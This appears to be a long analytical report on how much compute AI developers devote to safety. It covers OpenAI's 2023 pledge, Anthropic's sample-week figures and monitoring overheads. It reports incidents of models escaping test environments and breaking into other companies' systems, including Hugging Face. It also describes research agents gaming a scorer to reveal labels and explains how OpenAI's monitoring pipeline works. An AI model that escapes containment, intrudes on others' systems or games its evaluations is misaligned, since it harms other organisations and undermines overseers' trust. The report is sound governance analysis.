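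Those judgements are a problem for any system of audited reports. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) suggests separate entries for AI R&D and safety R&D, so a company would have to assign each mixed project to one or the other. The company knows far more about its projects than an auditor does, and it may benefit from a favourable label.

AI Futures Project proposes a way to avoid most of these judgements. Companies would have to use a minimum share of their compute for research whose results and code they publish, with limited exceptions. A company that used this compute to improve capabilities would pay for all of it but share the benefits with its competitors, so it would have little reason to do so. The minimum would start at around 5 percent, low enough to do little harm if companies used all of it for capabilities, and could later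 rise to 25 percent. However, a company might keep its most advanced code out of these experiments to avoid leaking it, which would make the research less relevant to the models that matter most.

### Hard cases

Reinforcement learning from human feedback is the best-known technique that serves both safety and commercial purposes. It can teach a model to refuse dangerous requests and turn a text predictor into a product that people will pay for. People compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which answers they prefer, and the developer uses those predictions as scores for further training. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, helped invent the method while at OpenAI, and Wiblin calls it a key technique that made ChatGPT possible.

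Under Larsen and Dean's rule, this is clearly capabilities work. It probably is under Westover and Sheffield's approach too, because a method with such broad effects is hard to describe as a narrow safety activity. Anthropic's rule gives no obvious answer, because it requires weighing a safety benefit against a commercial one, and the two have no common unit. The label also depends on when it is assigned. Someone labelling the first experiments, before ChatGPT existed, could have called them alignment research in good faith and been wrong about their main effect.

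An evaluation can stop counting as safety compute after the developer has run it. Evaluations and reinforcement learning both need a set of tasks and a way to score the answers, so a developer that builds a test of whether models can do AI research could later use the same tasks to train a model to do it better. Larsen and Dean propose that companies record whether each use of a model, including evaluations, contributes to training. But a developer may reuse an evaluation months later, and would then have to correct a figure it had already published. In the example week, relabelling all the evaluations would lower the safety share from 6 percent to 4 percent.

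The developer could instead leave the original evaluation under safety and count only the later training as capabilities. This is simpler, but it would let a company develop its training tasks under the safety label. Westover and Sheffield want a definition that withstands this sort of relabelling. Some benchmarks are meant from the start as targets for improvement. Cotton-Barratt suggests building tests of conceptual research ability that AI researchers can use to make models better at alignment theory, which would serve a safety purpose by increasing a capability.

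Oversight methods are similarly hard to classify. Suppose a developer trains a model to find mistakes in code that other models write. Using this critic to help human supervisors catch sabotage they would have missed counts as internal monitoring. Using its scores to train the next coding model counts as capabilities R&D. The developer can count the compute for these two uses separately, but both depend on the same training run. Larsen and Dean's rule would classify the compute for that run as capabilities. A limit on capabilities compute would then restrict the developer's work on better oversight, even if it wanted the critic mainly for safety.

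A third option is to estimate how much safety research also advances capabilities. When AI Futures Project modelled its proposal, it assumed that safety research using 25 percent of a company's compute would advance capabilities as much as another 5 percent spent on capabilities R&D. At that rate, the 22,000 chip-hours of alignment and interpretability in the example week would advance capabilities as much as 4,400 chip-hours of capabilities R&D. A developer could publish both numbers instead of classifying the work as only safety or only capabilities. But the true rate probably varies a great deal between projects.

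Agents that do alignment research use compute to run themselves and their experiments, and a monitor that checks what they do may use more. Larsen and Dean's proposed records would link each job to the agent that started it, so a developer could trace the compute behind an alignment project. The agent's training is harder to label as safety or capabilities work. Cotton-Barratt argues that the abilities an agent needs for empirical alignment research overlap very heavily with those it needs for capabilities research. Running an agent on an alignment experiment can therefore be safety work even when training that agent was capabilities work.

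Direct alignment work by agents is harder to classify. Cotton-Barratt's examples include having AI systems audit the tasks and data used to train another model. In a single pass, an agent might remove tasks that reward cheating, which makes that model more honest, and repair tasks with faulty scoring, which makes it a better programmer. A developer could split the agent's compute by counting each kind of correction, but many corrections would improve both honesty and programming.

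Agents also make it harder to compare safety shares over time. A human researcher who spends a day reading experimental results uses almost no compute, while an agent uses compute the whole time it reads them. If a company hands that work to agents, its safety compute rises even if the amount of research stays the same. Capabilities research is moving to agents too, so the safety share could go up or down depending on which kind of work moves faster.

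## OpenAI's promise of 20 percent for safety

On 5 July 2023, OpenAI promised 20 percent of its compute to safety, the highest published share. It also announced a research team called Superalignment, led by its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and its head of alignment, Jan Leike. The team aimed to work out within four years how to control superintelligence, meaning AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI disbanded it ten months later. People familiar with the team's work say it never got close to a fifth of the company's compute, while OpenAI maintains that it is keeping its promise. The dispute is hard to settle because OpenAI left out most of the terms needed to check the promise.

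### What OpenAI promised

OpenAI makes the promise twice in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023). In the subheading, it introduces the new team and dedicates "20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". Further down, it dedicates "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to superintelligence alignment and says it expects many teams to contribute.

The promise therefore covered 20 percent of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, regardless of how much it acquired later. A few weeks after the announcement, Leike told Wiblin that "secured" meant everything OpenAI had access to at the time plus everything it had placed purchase orders for. OpenAI published neither amount. AI developers order much of their compute well in advance, so the total may have been much larger than what OpenAI had running that summer.

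In OpenAI's promise, "over the next four years" most naturally describes when the company would use the compute, but it could also describe which compute the 20 percent was taken from, namely the capacity OpenAI had already arranged to receive up to mid-2027. The South China Morning Post paraphrased the promise as 20 percent of the compute power OpenAI "has secured over the next four years", which fits the second reading better.

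Even on the first reading, "compute" can mean a stock of chips or the work those chips do. If OpenAI set aside a fifth of its 2023 chips for four years, safety researchers would get 20 percent of the 2023 fleet's output every year. If it set aside a fifth of one year's output and spread that over four years, they would get 5 percent a year. A source quoted in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous kind of AI* (Kahn, 2024) said that the team itself didn't know which was right, and that the promise could even have meant 1 or 2 percent a year for three years, with most of the promised compute coming in the fourth.

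OpenAI was also vague about who would use the compute. In Filan's interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), Leike said the compute was for "this effort, or to the effort of aligning superintelligence". He was clearer with Wiblin, saying it was for solving the problem and "not necessarily for this particular team". For example, his team might develop a method, and another team might then use most of the compute to scale it up.

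So the promise covered more than one team from the start, but not all safety work. OpenAI described the new team's work as additional to its existing work on misuse, disinformation, bias and the safety of products such as ChatGPT. Leike told Wiblin that this existing work, including fixing jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) and monitoring for abuse, had to continue alongside the new project.

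### How fast a fixed amount shrinks

The table assumes that OpenAI's compute triples in every year of the promise, as its power capacity roughly did in 2024 and 2025. It sets compute in July 2023 at 100 units, excludes chips on order and holds compute constant within each year.

| Year of the promise | Fleet | Share if safety gets 20 units a year | Share if safety gets 5 units a year |
|---|---|---|---|
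| July 2023 to June 2024 | 100 | 20% | 5% |
| July 2024 to June 2025 | 300 | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| July 2025 to June 2026 | 900 | 2.2% | 0.6% |
| July 2026 to June 2027 | 2,700 | 0.7% | 0.2% |

Over the four years, safety work would get 2 percent of OpenAI's compute on the first reading and 0.5 percent on the second. A promise of 20 percent of all compute each year would give safety work ten times as much as the first reading and forty times as much as the second. Including chips on order would raise the shares, but they would still fall by two-thirds each year. For example, if OpenAI had ordered as many chips as it was running in July 2023, every share in the table would double.

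Many people nevertheless understood the promise as 20 percent of all OpenAI's compute. Wiblin introduced the interview by saying that OpenAI would give "over 20% of their computational resources" to the project. He later asked Leike a sceptical listener's question, and Leike had to explain what the 20 percent was a percentage of.

Epoch AI's estimates of OpenAI's computing stock and its growth imply that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 110,000 H100 chips at the end of 2023 and 1.74 million two years later. If the stock in July 2023 was close to the year-end figure, a fifth of it was about 22,000 H100-equivalents. OpenAI's end-2025 stock could do a year of that fifth's work in less than five days, and four years of it in about 18 days. OpenAI could therefore neglect the promise for most of the period and still deliver the full amount near the end with a small share of its computing capacity.

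Leike told Wiblin that the promise should be compared with OpenAI's earlier investment in alignment, not with its capabilities spending, and that the increase was much more than threefold. AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023) quotes him writing on Twitter that "20% of compute is not a small amount". He had a point, since the number of experiments a team can run depends on how many chips it has, whatever share of the company's chips that is. But this defence gets weaker over four years, because newer models tend to need more compute to study, so a fixed amount allows fewer experiments on them.

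### What the team received

In May 2024, Kahn spoke to about half a dozen people familiar with the Superalignment team's work, who all said its allocation never came close to 20 percent of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. OpenAI reviewed its compute budgets every quarter, and between reviews researchers could request extra capacity, known as "flex" compute. The sources said senior managers routinely turned down the team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, told the team about the refusals, and others, including chief technology officer Mira Murati, took part in the decisions.

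The team of about 25 people published some research, including experiments, released in December 2023, in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one. One source said the lack of compute held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

Leike resigned in May 2024, two days after Sutskever left, and wrote on X that in recent months his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI then disbanded the team and moved its remaining members to other work. Leike's statement is valuable because he co-led the team and spoke under his own name, but he gave no number. Kahn's other sources were anonymous, some because they feared losing their jobs or their OpenAI shares. The company didn't respond to Kahn's questions.

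The sources disagreed about when the compute shortages began. Five said access got worse after November 2023, when OpenAI's board, including Sutskever, fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, and a staff revolt brought him back. Sutskever never returned to work, and the team lost the one member influential enough to win arguments over compute. Another source said the shortages dated from the team's first days. If that is right, the boardroom dispute can't fully explain them, and OpenAI may never have planned to give the team a fifth of its compute.

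Leike told Wiblin in 2023 that no existing alignment method was ready to use at scale. A slow start would have been reasonable if the team had nothing large to run, but that doesn't explain why OpenAI refused requests for chips that the team wanted to use. In the same interview, Leike was confident that a good plan would get his team even more than the promised 20 percent.

The only published figure is from April 2026, when The New Yorker reported that the team got about 1 to 2 percent, on the oldest hardware, according to a summary by Tech Brew, a business newsletter. If this is a share of the July 2023 stock, the team received less than half of the 5 percent that an even spread over four years would have given it. If it is a share of the fleet at the time, the shortfall may have been smaller. A fleet that triples in a year grows about 2.5-fold in ten months, so at that rate 2 percent of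 OpenAI's fleet in May 2024 would have equalled 5 percent of the July 2023 stock. If the figure counts chips, the team's share in H100-equivalents was lower, because its chips were the oldest.

On either base, the New Yorker's figure rules out the reading in which the team itself got a fifth of the 2023 stock every year, but it is consistent with the back-loaded schedule that Kahn's source described. If safety work used 1 or 2 percent of the 2023 stock in each of the first three years, OpenAI would have to give it another 14 to 17 percent in the fourth. With compute tripling each year, that would be only 0.5 to 0.6 percent of the fourth year's fleet. The four years don't end until July 2027, so OpenAI still has time to meet the literal promise, although the team it announced with the promise no longer exists.

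### How OpenAI restated the promise

After Leike resigned, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, used X to set out their own view of safety work. According to Kahn, they put much more emphasis on testing models under development than on theoretical work to make future, more powerful models safe. OpenAI had announced a different priority in 2023.

Two months later, in a letter published by the Office of Senator Schatz (2024), five US senators asked OpenAI whether it would honour its commitment to dedicate 20 percent of its computing resources to AI safety research. They asked what steps it was taking to do so or, if it didn't plan to, what percentage safety research was getting. Their question didn't mention that the 20 percent was based on OpenAI's computing resources in 2023 or that it was meant for work on superintelligence, which made it easier for OpenAI to answer yes.

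OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, replied on 31 July that the company would keep its promise, as BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says Dedicated to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024) reports. Kwon wrote that OpenAI had always intended the commitment to apply to safety efforts across the company, "not just to a specific team". His answer on compute didn't include how much safety work had used so far. Altman repeated the commitment the next day in a post that NDTV's copy of the same story (2024) reproduces.

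| Statement | Share and base | Period | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announcement, July 2023 | 20% of compute secured to date | Next four years | Superintelligence alignment, with many teams contributing |
| Letter to senators, July 2024 | At least 20% of the compute it had secured | "Multi-year" | AI safety across the company |
| Altman's post, August 2024 | At least 20% of "the computing resources" | None given | Safety efforts across the company |

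OpenAI was right to say that the promise had never been for one team only, as both the announcement and Leike's interview with Wiblin show. But nothing in the 2023 text supports changing the purpose from superintelligence alignment to AI safety in general, and OpenAI listed its other safety work separately there. This change also does the most to make the promise easier to keep, because under a broad definition OpenAI could count dangerous-capability evaluations, monitoring and some of the training that shapes ChatGPT's behaviour, much of which it would probably have done anyway.

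Altman's version also leaves out the 2023 base, which makes it a much bigger promise if taken literally. OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, and 20 percent of that is $1.4 billion, compared with about $470 million or $120 million for the second-year shares in the earlier table. Altman probably meant to repeat the old promise, since he introduced the post with "as we said last july", but someone who read only the post would not know about the smaller base.

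### The Musk trial

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, sued the company over its move away from being a nonprofit, not over the 2023 promise. The case went to trial in Oakland in spring 2026 and might have made internal compute records public, but the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, told the lawyers that it was "not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence", according to AP's *Worries about AI’s risks to humanity loom over the trial pitting Musk* (2026).

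Sutskever testified that the Superalignment team had been doing OpenAI's most important work "for the long term", according to AI News' *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster* (2026). His testimony supports the view that OpenAI's leaders once took the project seriously, but it doesn't indicate how many chips the team had.

Rosie Campbell, who had worked on another OpenAI safety team, testified that the company became more focused on products and less on research. Piedmont Exedra, a local news site, reports that Campbell learned at the end of 2024 that her team and Superalignment would close, although Kahn had reported the end of Superalignment in May of that year. Under cross-examination, Campbell agreed that OpenAI needed huge amounts of compute for commercial products but said that its mission didn't necessarily require them. Her reported testimony included no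 figure for safety's share of compute.

The jury sided with OpenAI after less than two hours. KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* (2026) reports that the defence had argued Musk sued too late. The verdict therefore doesn't show whether OpenAI kept its promise about compute.

### Terms that would have made the promise checkable

OpenAI could have removed most of the ambiguity by stating an amount of compute. If the base was 110,000 H100-equivalents, a fifth of the chips for four years comes to about 770 million H100-equivalent hours, and a fifth of one year's output to about 193 million. With either number, the team and the public would have known what OpenAI had promised. If the unit had been based on performance, the company also couldn't have counted its oldest chips as equal to its newest.

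The promise also needed a schedule. If OpenAI had set a minimum for each quarter, the team's leaders could have identified a shortfall by the end of 2023. OpenAI promised only a four-year total, so it can wait until June 2027 to provide the compute, and the team had planned to solve the problem by then. Compute provided in the last few months would come too late for most of the research it was meant to support.

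OpenAI would also have had to specify which work counted and how much compute that work already used. Most of its previous alignment team joined Superalignment, according to AIwire, so some of the promised compute could have gone to existing projects. Without a starting figure, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI increased its safety compute or just relabeled existing work.

OpenAI also did not specify who would control the chips. The team had to request them from executives who were also responsible for the company's other research and who could refuse. A reserved allocation under Leike and Sutskever's control would have given the team a claim it could enforce, at least inside the company, but reserved chips may sit idle while researchers prepare experiments unless other teams can borrow them.

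OpenAI didn't promise to report how much compute it had used for safety, and it gave no outsider the right to check. Reporting on a fixed amount would have been fairly simple, because the company could have published the computing hours used for safety without revealing its total compute. A share of current compute would have kept pace with OpenAI's growth, but an auditor would also have needed to see the company's total compute to check it.

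## What companies reported about their safety share in 2026

OpenAI never had to report how much of its promised compute it had delivered. In August 2026, it published a figure of about 20 percent for the extra compute it needs to monitor some of its models while they work. In September, Anthropic voluntarily reported that about 6 percent of the compute it used for AI R&D in one week of July went to safety. The two figures measure different things against different bases, and neither is a share of the company's total compute.

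### Anthropic's sample week

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published on 17 September, introduces three measures: how much of the company's AI R&D AI itself performs, how well people can oversee its agents, and how it allocates compute. Anthropic reported that about 6 percent of its compute for AI research went to safety work from 13 to 20 July. Counting only the compute used for research that AI carried out itself, the share was 12 percent.

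Anthropic measures Claude's part in its R&D on a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without human involvement. At AL4, Claude can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Mint reports that Anthropic used Slack messages and other internal records to estimate that 26 percent of its R&D work had reached AL4 by August. Neither Mint nor Soni explains whether "AI-driven" in the compute figures means work at AL4 or something broader.

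The two percentages limit how much compute the AI-driven work can have used. Safety received 6 of every 100 units of R&D compute. If AI-driven work had used 50 units, the 12 percent of it that went to safety would account for all 6, leaving none for safety work led by people. So AI-driven work used at most about half of R&D compute. If it used 26 units, matching Claude's share of the work, about 4 percent of the other 74 went to safety. But its share of compute may differ from its share of the work, since one training run can use more chips than thousands of small tasks.

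Large training runs may also explain why safety's share was twice as high in AI-driven R&D as in R&D overall. These runs are mostly capabilities work, so if Anthropic still counts them as led by people, they lower safety's share of R&D outside the AI-driven category. Anthropic's safety researchers may also hand more of their work to agents than their colleagues do.

Some news reports misread the figures. Ghaffary wrote in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that 6 to 12 percent of Anthropic's computing resources went to "safety monitoring", depending on the type of research. This turns two separate shares into a range and changes the base from R&D compute to all compute. Six percent of Anthropic's R&D compute spending in the first half of 2026 would be about $356 million, while 6 to 12 percent of its total compute spending would be $537 million to $1.07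 billion. Ghaffary's version also narrows safety work to monitoring, although Anthropic's own examples were alignment, interpretability and evaluations.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* made a different mistake and reported that AI-driven R&D used 12 percent of R&D compute, which would make the figure a measure of automation rather than safety. Soni and Mint both covered Anthropic's post on the day it appeared, and both give the 12 percent as a safety share. Ghaffary's phrase about the type of research also fits their reading. EconoTimes published five weeks later and is the only source to describe the figure as it does.

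Anthropic calls its estimates conservative because it counts evenly mixed work as capability. If such projects used 8 percent of R&D compute, counting half of that compute as safety would raise the safety share from 6 to 10 percent. But the rule affects only evenly mixed work, and Anthropic itself judged whether each kind of work was mostly safety, mostly capability or evenly mixed.

A single week is also a small sample. If a training run using 30 of the 100 units had finished just before that week and the freed chips had gone to serving customers, the safety share of R&D compute would have risen to 8.6 percent with no additional safety experiments.

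July's share may also be a poor guide to the rest of the year. The day after the sample week ended, OpenAI announced the first in a series of incidents in which developers' models had broken into other organisations' systems, according to the timeline in KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Both companies changed their safety work afterwards, and Anthropic expects its numbers to change again if developers agree to slow down together.

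R&D took at least 66 percent of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026. If July was similar, and a dollar bought about as much compute for research as for serving, the 6 percent of R&D compute used for safety was roughly 4 to 6 percent of the company's total compute.

### What OpenAI's 20 percent measures

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped a test environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026), the company responded by pausing reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, while it tightened the security of its research systems and extended its monitoring. It also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold and ran smaller ones to check that its safeguards worked. The large run was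 still on hold on 26 August, according to The Rundown AI.

Before the incident, OpenAI had monitored the work it thought riskiest, mainly its own staff's use of frontier models and its frontier reinforcement learning runs. It now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which a model at least as capable as the model Sol uses tools. On 7 August, OpenAI concluded that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might have critical cyberattack capabilities. It then extended the requirement to all of Astra's tool use.

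The monitoring starts with small detectors that inspect the model's internal activity at every token (a word or part of a word) it produces. They pass anything worrying to automated investigators, which use much more compute and examine the model's actions and any available reasoning. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity.

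OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses compute equal to "roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored". Inference means running a model rather than training it. The figure varies substantially between workloads, possibly because some trigger the compute-intensive investigators far more often.

People who repeated OpenAI's 20 percent figure were often less precise about what it was a percentage of. *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* (Constantin, 2026) kept the original base, reporting that the system adds about 20 percent to the compute cost of whatever it covers, and that OpenAI said it would not bill customers for this. An August report in Fortune (2026) applied the figure to "aspects of training", which is vaguer and leaves out the evaluations. *Will Anthropic slow down?* (Heath, 2026) was the most explicit, cautioning that the figure "isn't 20% of all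 internal inference".

The share of all compute that goes to monitoring depends on how much of its compute OpenAI monitors. If it monitors half, then 50 of every 100 units are monitored, and the 20 percent overhead on those 50 adds 10 units. Monitoring then accounts for 10 of 110 units, or about 9 percent.

| Compute under monitoring, as a share of the original total | Monitoring as a share of the new total |
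|---|---|
| 10% | 2.0% |
| 25% | 4.8% |
| 50% | 9.1% |
| 100% | 16.7% |

Even if OpenAI monitored everything, the share would stay below 20 percent, because monitoring adds to the total compute. If OpenAI had no spare chips and took all the monitoring compute from the monitored work, the share in the 50 percent case would be slightly lower, at 8.3 percent.

The internal work covered by OpenAI's monitoring rules probably uses less than half of the company's compute. All of R&D took about half in 2025, and the rules leave out pre-training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, and anything a model does without tools. But OpenAI wrote the rules before it released Astra on 3 September. If they also apply to customers who use Astra with tools, they could cover a much larger share.

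The compute used for monitoring can grow quickly even if the overhead stays at 20 percent. OpenAI's median researcher used a little over $600 of coding-agent time a day at customer prices in mid-August and $2,400 by October, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). To the extent that those agents run Astra, monitoring has to grow with their use.

### Where OpenAI's compute went

Pausing a training run doesn't by itself put compute into safety, because the chips can go to experiments on another model, serve customers or sit idle. The best evidence of what happened at OpenAI is a set of measurements it published on 6 September, described in The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. After 7 August, Astra had to move into more secure environments. In the following week, the number of GPUs allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2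 percent. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2 percent, which offset about 85 percent of the drop.

Those percentages imply that Astra-class models' share of the GPUs in the workloads OpenAI analysed fell from about a quarter before the restriction to about 11 percent a week later. The total number of GPUs in those workloads fell by only about 2 percent. OpenAI concluded that compute stays valuable under new controls and shifts to other uses.

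How much of it went to safety is unclear, because OpenAI sorted the GPUs by model, not by purpose. Some may have gone to safety experiments on older models, but an experiment to improve an older model's programming would appear in the same 17.2 percent. Safety experiments on Astra may also have lost less than 59 percent, since OpenAI was moving safety and alignment work into the secure environments first.

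According to The Deep View's *OpenAI slows the frontier to regain control*, Altman said the slowdown had redirected a significant amount of compute and a significant number of researchers to alignment research and monitoring. He gave no percentage, but a figure attributed to Mark Chen is that 5 to 10 percent of compute moved from training new models to safety. Chen is in a position to know, because he or the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, makes the decisions about research compute, according to Greg Brockman in an interview summarised in Exame's *Precisamos levar os riscos a sério* (2026). Brockman also called allocating compute the hardest problem at OpenAI.

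OpenAI's August post doesn't include Chen's figure, and it's unclear whether "compute" means all of OpenAI's compute or only its R&D compute. If the 5 to 10 percent refers to all of the $50 billion that OpenAI planned to spend on compute in 2026, the move was worth $2.5 billion to $5 billion a year. If it refers to R&D compute, and R&D still had half of the total, the move was worth half as much. The figure describes an increase, so safety's total share also depends on the starting point, which OpenAI hasn't published. For example, a company that used 2 percent of its compute for safety before the move would use 7 to 12 percent afterward.

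The new monitoring may also account for most of Chen's figure. At a 20 percent overhead, monitoring a quarter to just over half of OpenAI's original compute would use 5 to 10 percent of the new total. Adding Chen's figure to the monitoring overhead could therefore count the same chips twice. Alignment researchers also may not have received most of the compute that moved.

The evidence that staff time shifted toward safety is better than the evidence that compute did. OpenAI recorded 77 percent more working weeks on safety and alignment in September 2026 than in January, the largest absolute increase of any major research area. The growth came from new hires and from researchers who switched fields, and it sped up after the Hugging Face incident. More researchers usually want more compute, but working weeks don't show whether they got it.

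Experts told Fortune in early August that the compute used to investigate the incident had probably cost OpenAI between $4 million and $15 million. At $50 billion a year, OpenAI spends $15 million on compute in less than three hours.

OpenAI paused training again in September, this time on its most powerful models, after one of its research models exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. Training resumed on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*.

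### Anthropic's delay in November

Anthropic at first saw no need to follow OpenAI. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic said in August it wouldn't have to pause work on its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. By 2 September, Fortune (2026) had reported training pauses at both companies.

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a longer delay of at least six weeks. The company had moved the pre-training of its next frontier model from November to January. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company wanted the time to protect its model weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) and to improve alignment. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision, and argued that six weeks is substantial when only a few months often separate the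 leading US companies.

Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mostly from its pre-training, reinforcement learning and inference teams. It is now moving more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders. Anthropic made the announcement eleven days after its shares began trading. Heath wrote in August that a pause like OpenAI's would probably have caused a strong market reaction at a listed company. The delay is some evidence that a listing doesn't rule out such decisions.

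Mathur's account includes no figure for compute. Six weeks without a large pre-training run would free many chips, and Anthropic pays for most of its capacity whether or not the chips are in use. It could have given them to the reassigned staff, but it also had customers it couldn't serve and other models to train. OpenAI's experience in August suggests that Anthropic would quickly use most of the capacity for something else, which might or might not be safety work.

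The reassigned staff may not need many chips either. Part of their work is security, where Anthropic says it has found and fixed more than 18,000 problems in its internal systems. Another project is replacing outside software with in-house code, which probably takes much less compute than an alignment experiment on a frontier model. Anthropic has also set up restricted clusters for training and running its most sensitive models. These clusters make the work safer but don't change its purpose, so a training run inside one is still capabilities R&D.

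Safety's share of R&D compute could therefore have risen in December because the reassigned staff ran more safety experiments, because Anthropic lent research chips to customers, or because postponing the run reduced total R&D compute. Data from a new sample week would not distinguish between these explanations unless Anthropic also published the amounts of compute behind the percentage.

### Other developers

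Reports on Anthropic's and OpenAI's figures cite no safety share from Google DeepMind, Meta, SpaceXAI or any Chinese developer. This is only weak evidence that no such figures exist, but without them, most of the industry can't be compared.

Some of these companies do test their models for dangerous capabilities. KTVU's timeline includes incidents in which Google's Gemini and Meta's Muse broke into other companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. A startup called Irregular ran the Muse test, and a developer might leave a contractor's compute out of its own total. Anthropic disclosed that it had reviewed 141,000 evaluation runs for similar break-ins, but that number doesn't show how much compute the runs used, because a run can last a few seconds or many hours.

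It is unclear whether DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, ran any safety tests. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* found no mention of pre-release safety tests in the documentation for DeepSeek's V3.2 model, released in December 2025. The company may have run tests without publishing the results.

### Which figures can be compared

| Figure | What it counts | Base | Period | Who checked it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
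| Anthropic, about 6% | Safety work such as alignment, interpretability and evaluations | AI R&D compute | 13–20 July 2026 | Nobody outside Anthropic at publication |
| Anthropic, about 12% | Safety work within AI-driven R&D | Compute for AI-driven R&D | 13–20 July 2026 | Nobody outside Anthropic at publication |
| OpenAI, about 20% | Monitoring | Inference compute under monitoring | Estimate from August 2026 | OpenAI's own estimate |
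| OpenAI, 5–10% (attributed to Chen) | Compute moved from training new models to safety | Unclear | After the July 2026 incident | No known outside check |
| OpenAI, up 77% | Working weeks on safety and alignment | Level in January 2026 | January to September 2026 | OpenAI's own records |

Only Anthropic's two percentages come from the same company and week and use the same classification rule. They indicate that safety made up a larger share of Anthropic's AI-driven R&D than of its R&D as a whole. They don't show that automation increased safety work, because that would require figures from before agents did so much of the research.

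Anthropic's 6 percent and OpenAI's 20 percent may cover entirely different work. Anthropic also monitors its agents, and Soni reports that it blocked about one in 47,000 of the more than one billion decisions they made in August. It isn't clear whether the 6 percent includes the compute for that monitoring. Suppose it doesn't, that running the agents takes 25 percent of Anthropic's R&D compute, and that monitoring them takes 20 percent as much compute as running them, as at OpenAI. Monitoring would then use another 5 percent of R&D compute, and Anthropic could report 11 percent under a broader definition. OpenAI has given no figure for the compute it uses for alignment research, interpretability or evaluations, so it has no figure comparable to Anthropic's 6 percent.

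The 20 percent that OpenAI promised in 2023 matches its monitoring overhead only by coincidence, since the two percentages have different bases.

Comparisons over time within one company are more promising. Anthropic plans to publish its measures regularly and intends to have embedded evaluators from several outside organisations monitor them, with access comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams. If it keeps the same rule for mixed work, readers could compare a second figure with July's. That figure should preferably cover a whole quarter, so that a single training run can't move it much. OpenAI's overhead is harder to compare over time. A fall from 20 to 10 percent could mean that OpenAI had found a more efficient method of monitoring, that the work it monitored had become less suspicious, or that it was examining each case less thoroughly.

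## Whether safety research and testing need more compute

The argument for giving safety a larger share of compute has three premises: safety results depend on experiments that use a lot of compute, safety teams have less than they need, and they would make good use of more. A low share, such as Anthropic's 6 percent, isn't enough to show that a safety team needs more compute, because the team may have few experiments that would use it.

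### What a safety experiment can cost

In April 2026, Anthropic published an unusually detailed account of what one piece of alignment research cost. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine AI agents look for ways to train a strong model using labels from a weaker model that makes many mistakes. The task stands in for a future problem in which people have to supervise AI systems smarter than themselves.

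The score is the share of a performance gap that a method recovers. Suppose the weak model gets 60 percent of answers right, and the strong model would get 80 percent after training on correct labels. A method that brings the strong model to 75 percent recovers 15 of the 20 points, a score of 0.75.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and scored 0.23 on a test of which chat answers people prefer. The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.97 within five days and 800 combined hours of work. Anthropic puts the cost at about $18,000 in tokens and model training, or $22 per agent-hour.

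The comparison favours the agents somewhat. They worked more hours than the two people and could invent methods, while the people tuned existing ones. They could also submit answers to the scoring system as often as they liked, and some abused this, for example by changing a single answer and seeing whether the score rose, which revealed the correct label. But the agents' best method also worked on mathematics and programming data that they hadn't used to develop it, so cheating can't explain the whole result. Another method worked on mathematics but failed on programming.

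The two models in the experiment had only 0.5 billion and 4 billion parameters, and each training run took less than two hours. Wen and colleagues then tried one of the better methods, which had scored 0.78, on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. The method improved the result by half a point, too small to distinguish from noise. They suspect that they applied it badly and that a richer version might still work.

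That failure is good evidence that some safety research needs far more than $18,000 of compute. A method that works on a small model may fail on a large one, or vice versa. Reinforcement learning approaches mostly failed in this experiment because the small models weren't capable enough. To find out which methods work on frontier models, researchers have to train frontier models with them. If half of the $18,000 paid for training runs, repeating those runs with the same data on a model a hundred times larger would cost about $900,000.

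Other safety research uses little compute at any scale. For example, deciding what an honest model should do when its instructions conflict takes time and expertise much more than compute. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023), in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, argue that developers can't solve the main safety problems "by simply using more computing power to train bigger models", and that some of these problems may need leaps of understanding. Their argument leaves room for compute-heavy experiments on bigger models, but it suggests that people will have to supply some of the missing ideas.

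### What testing costs

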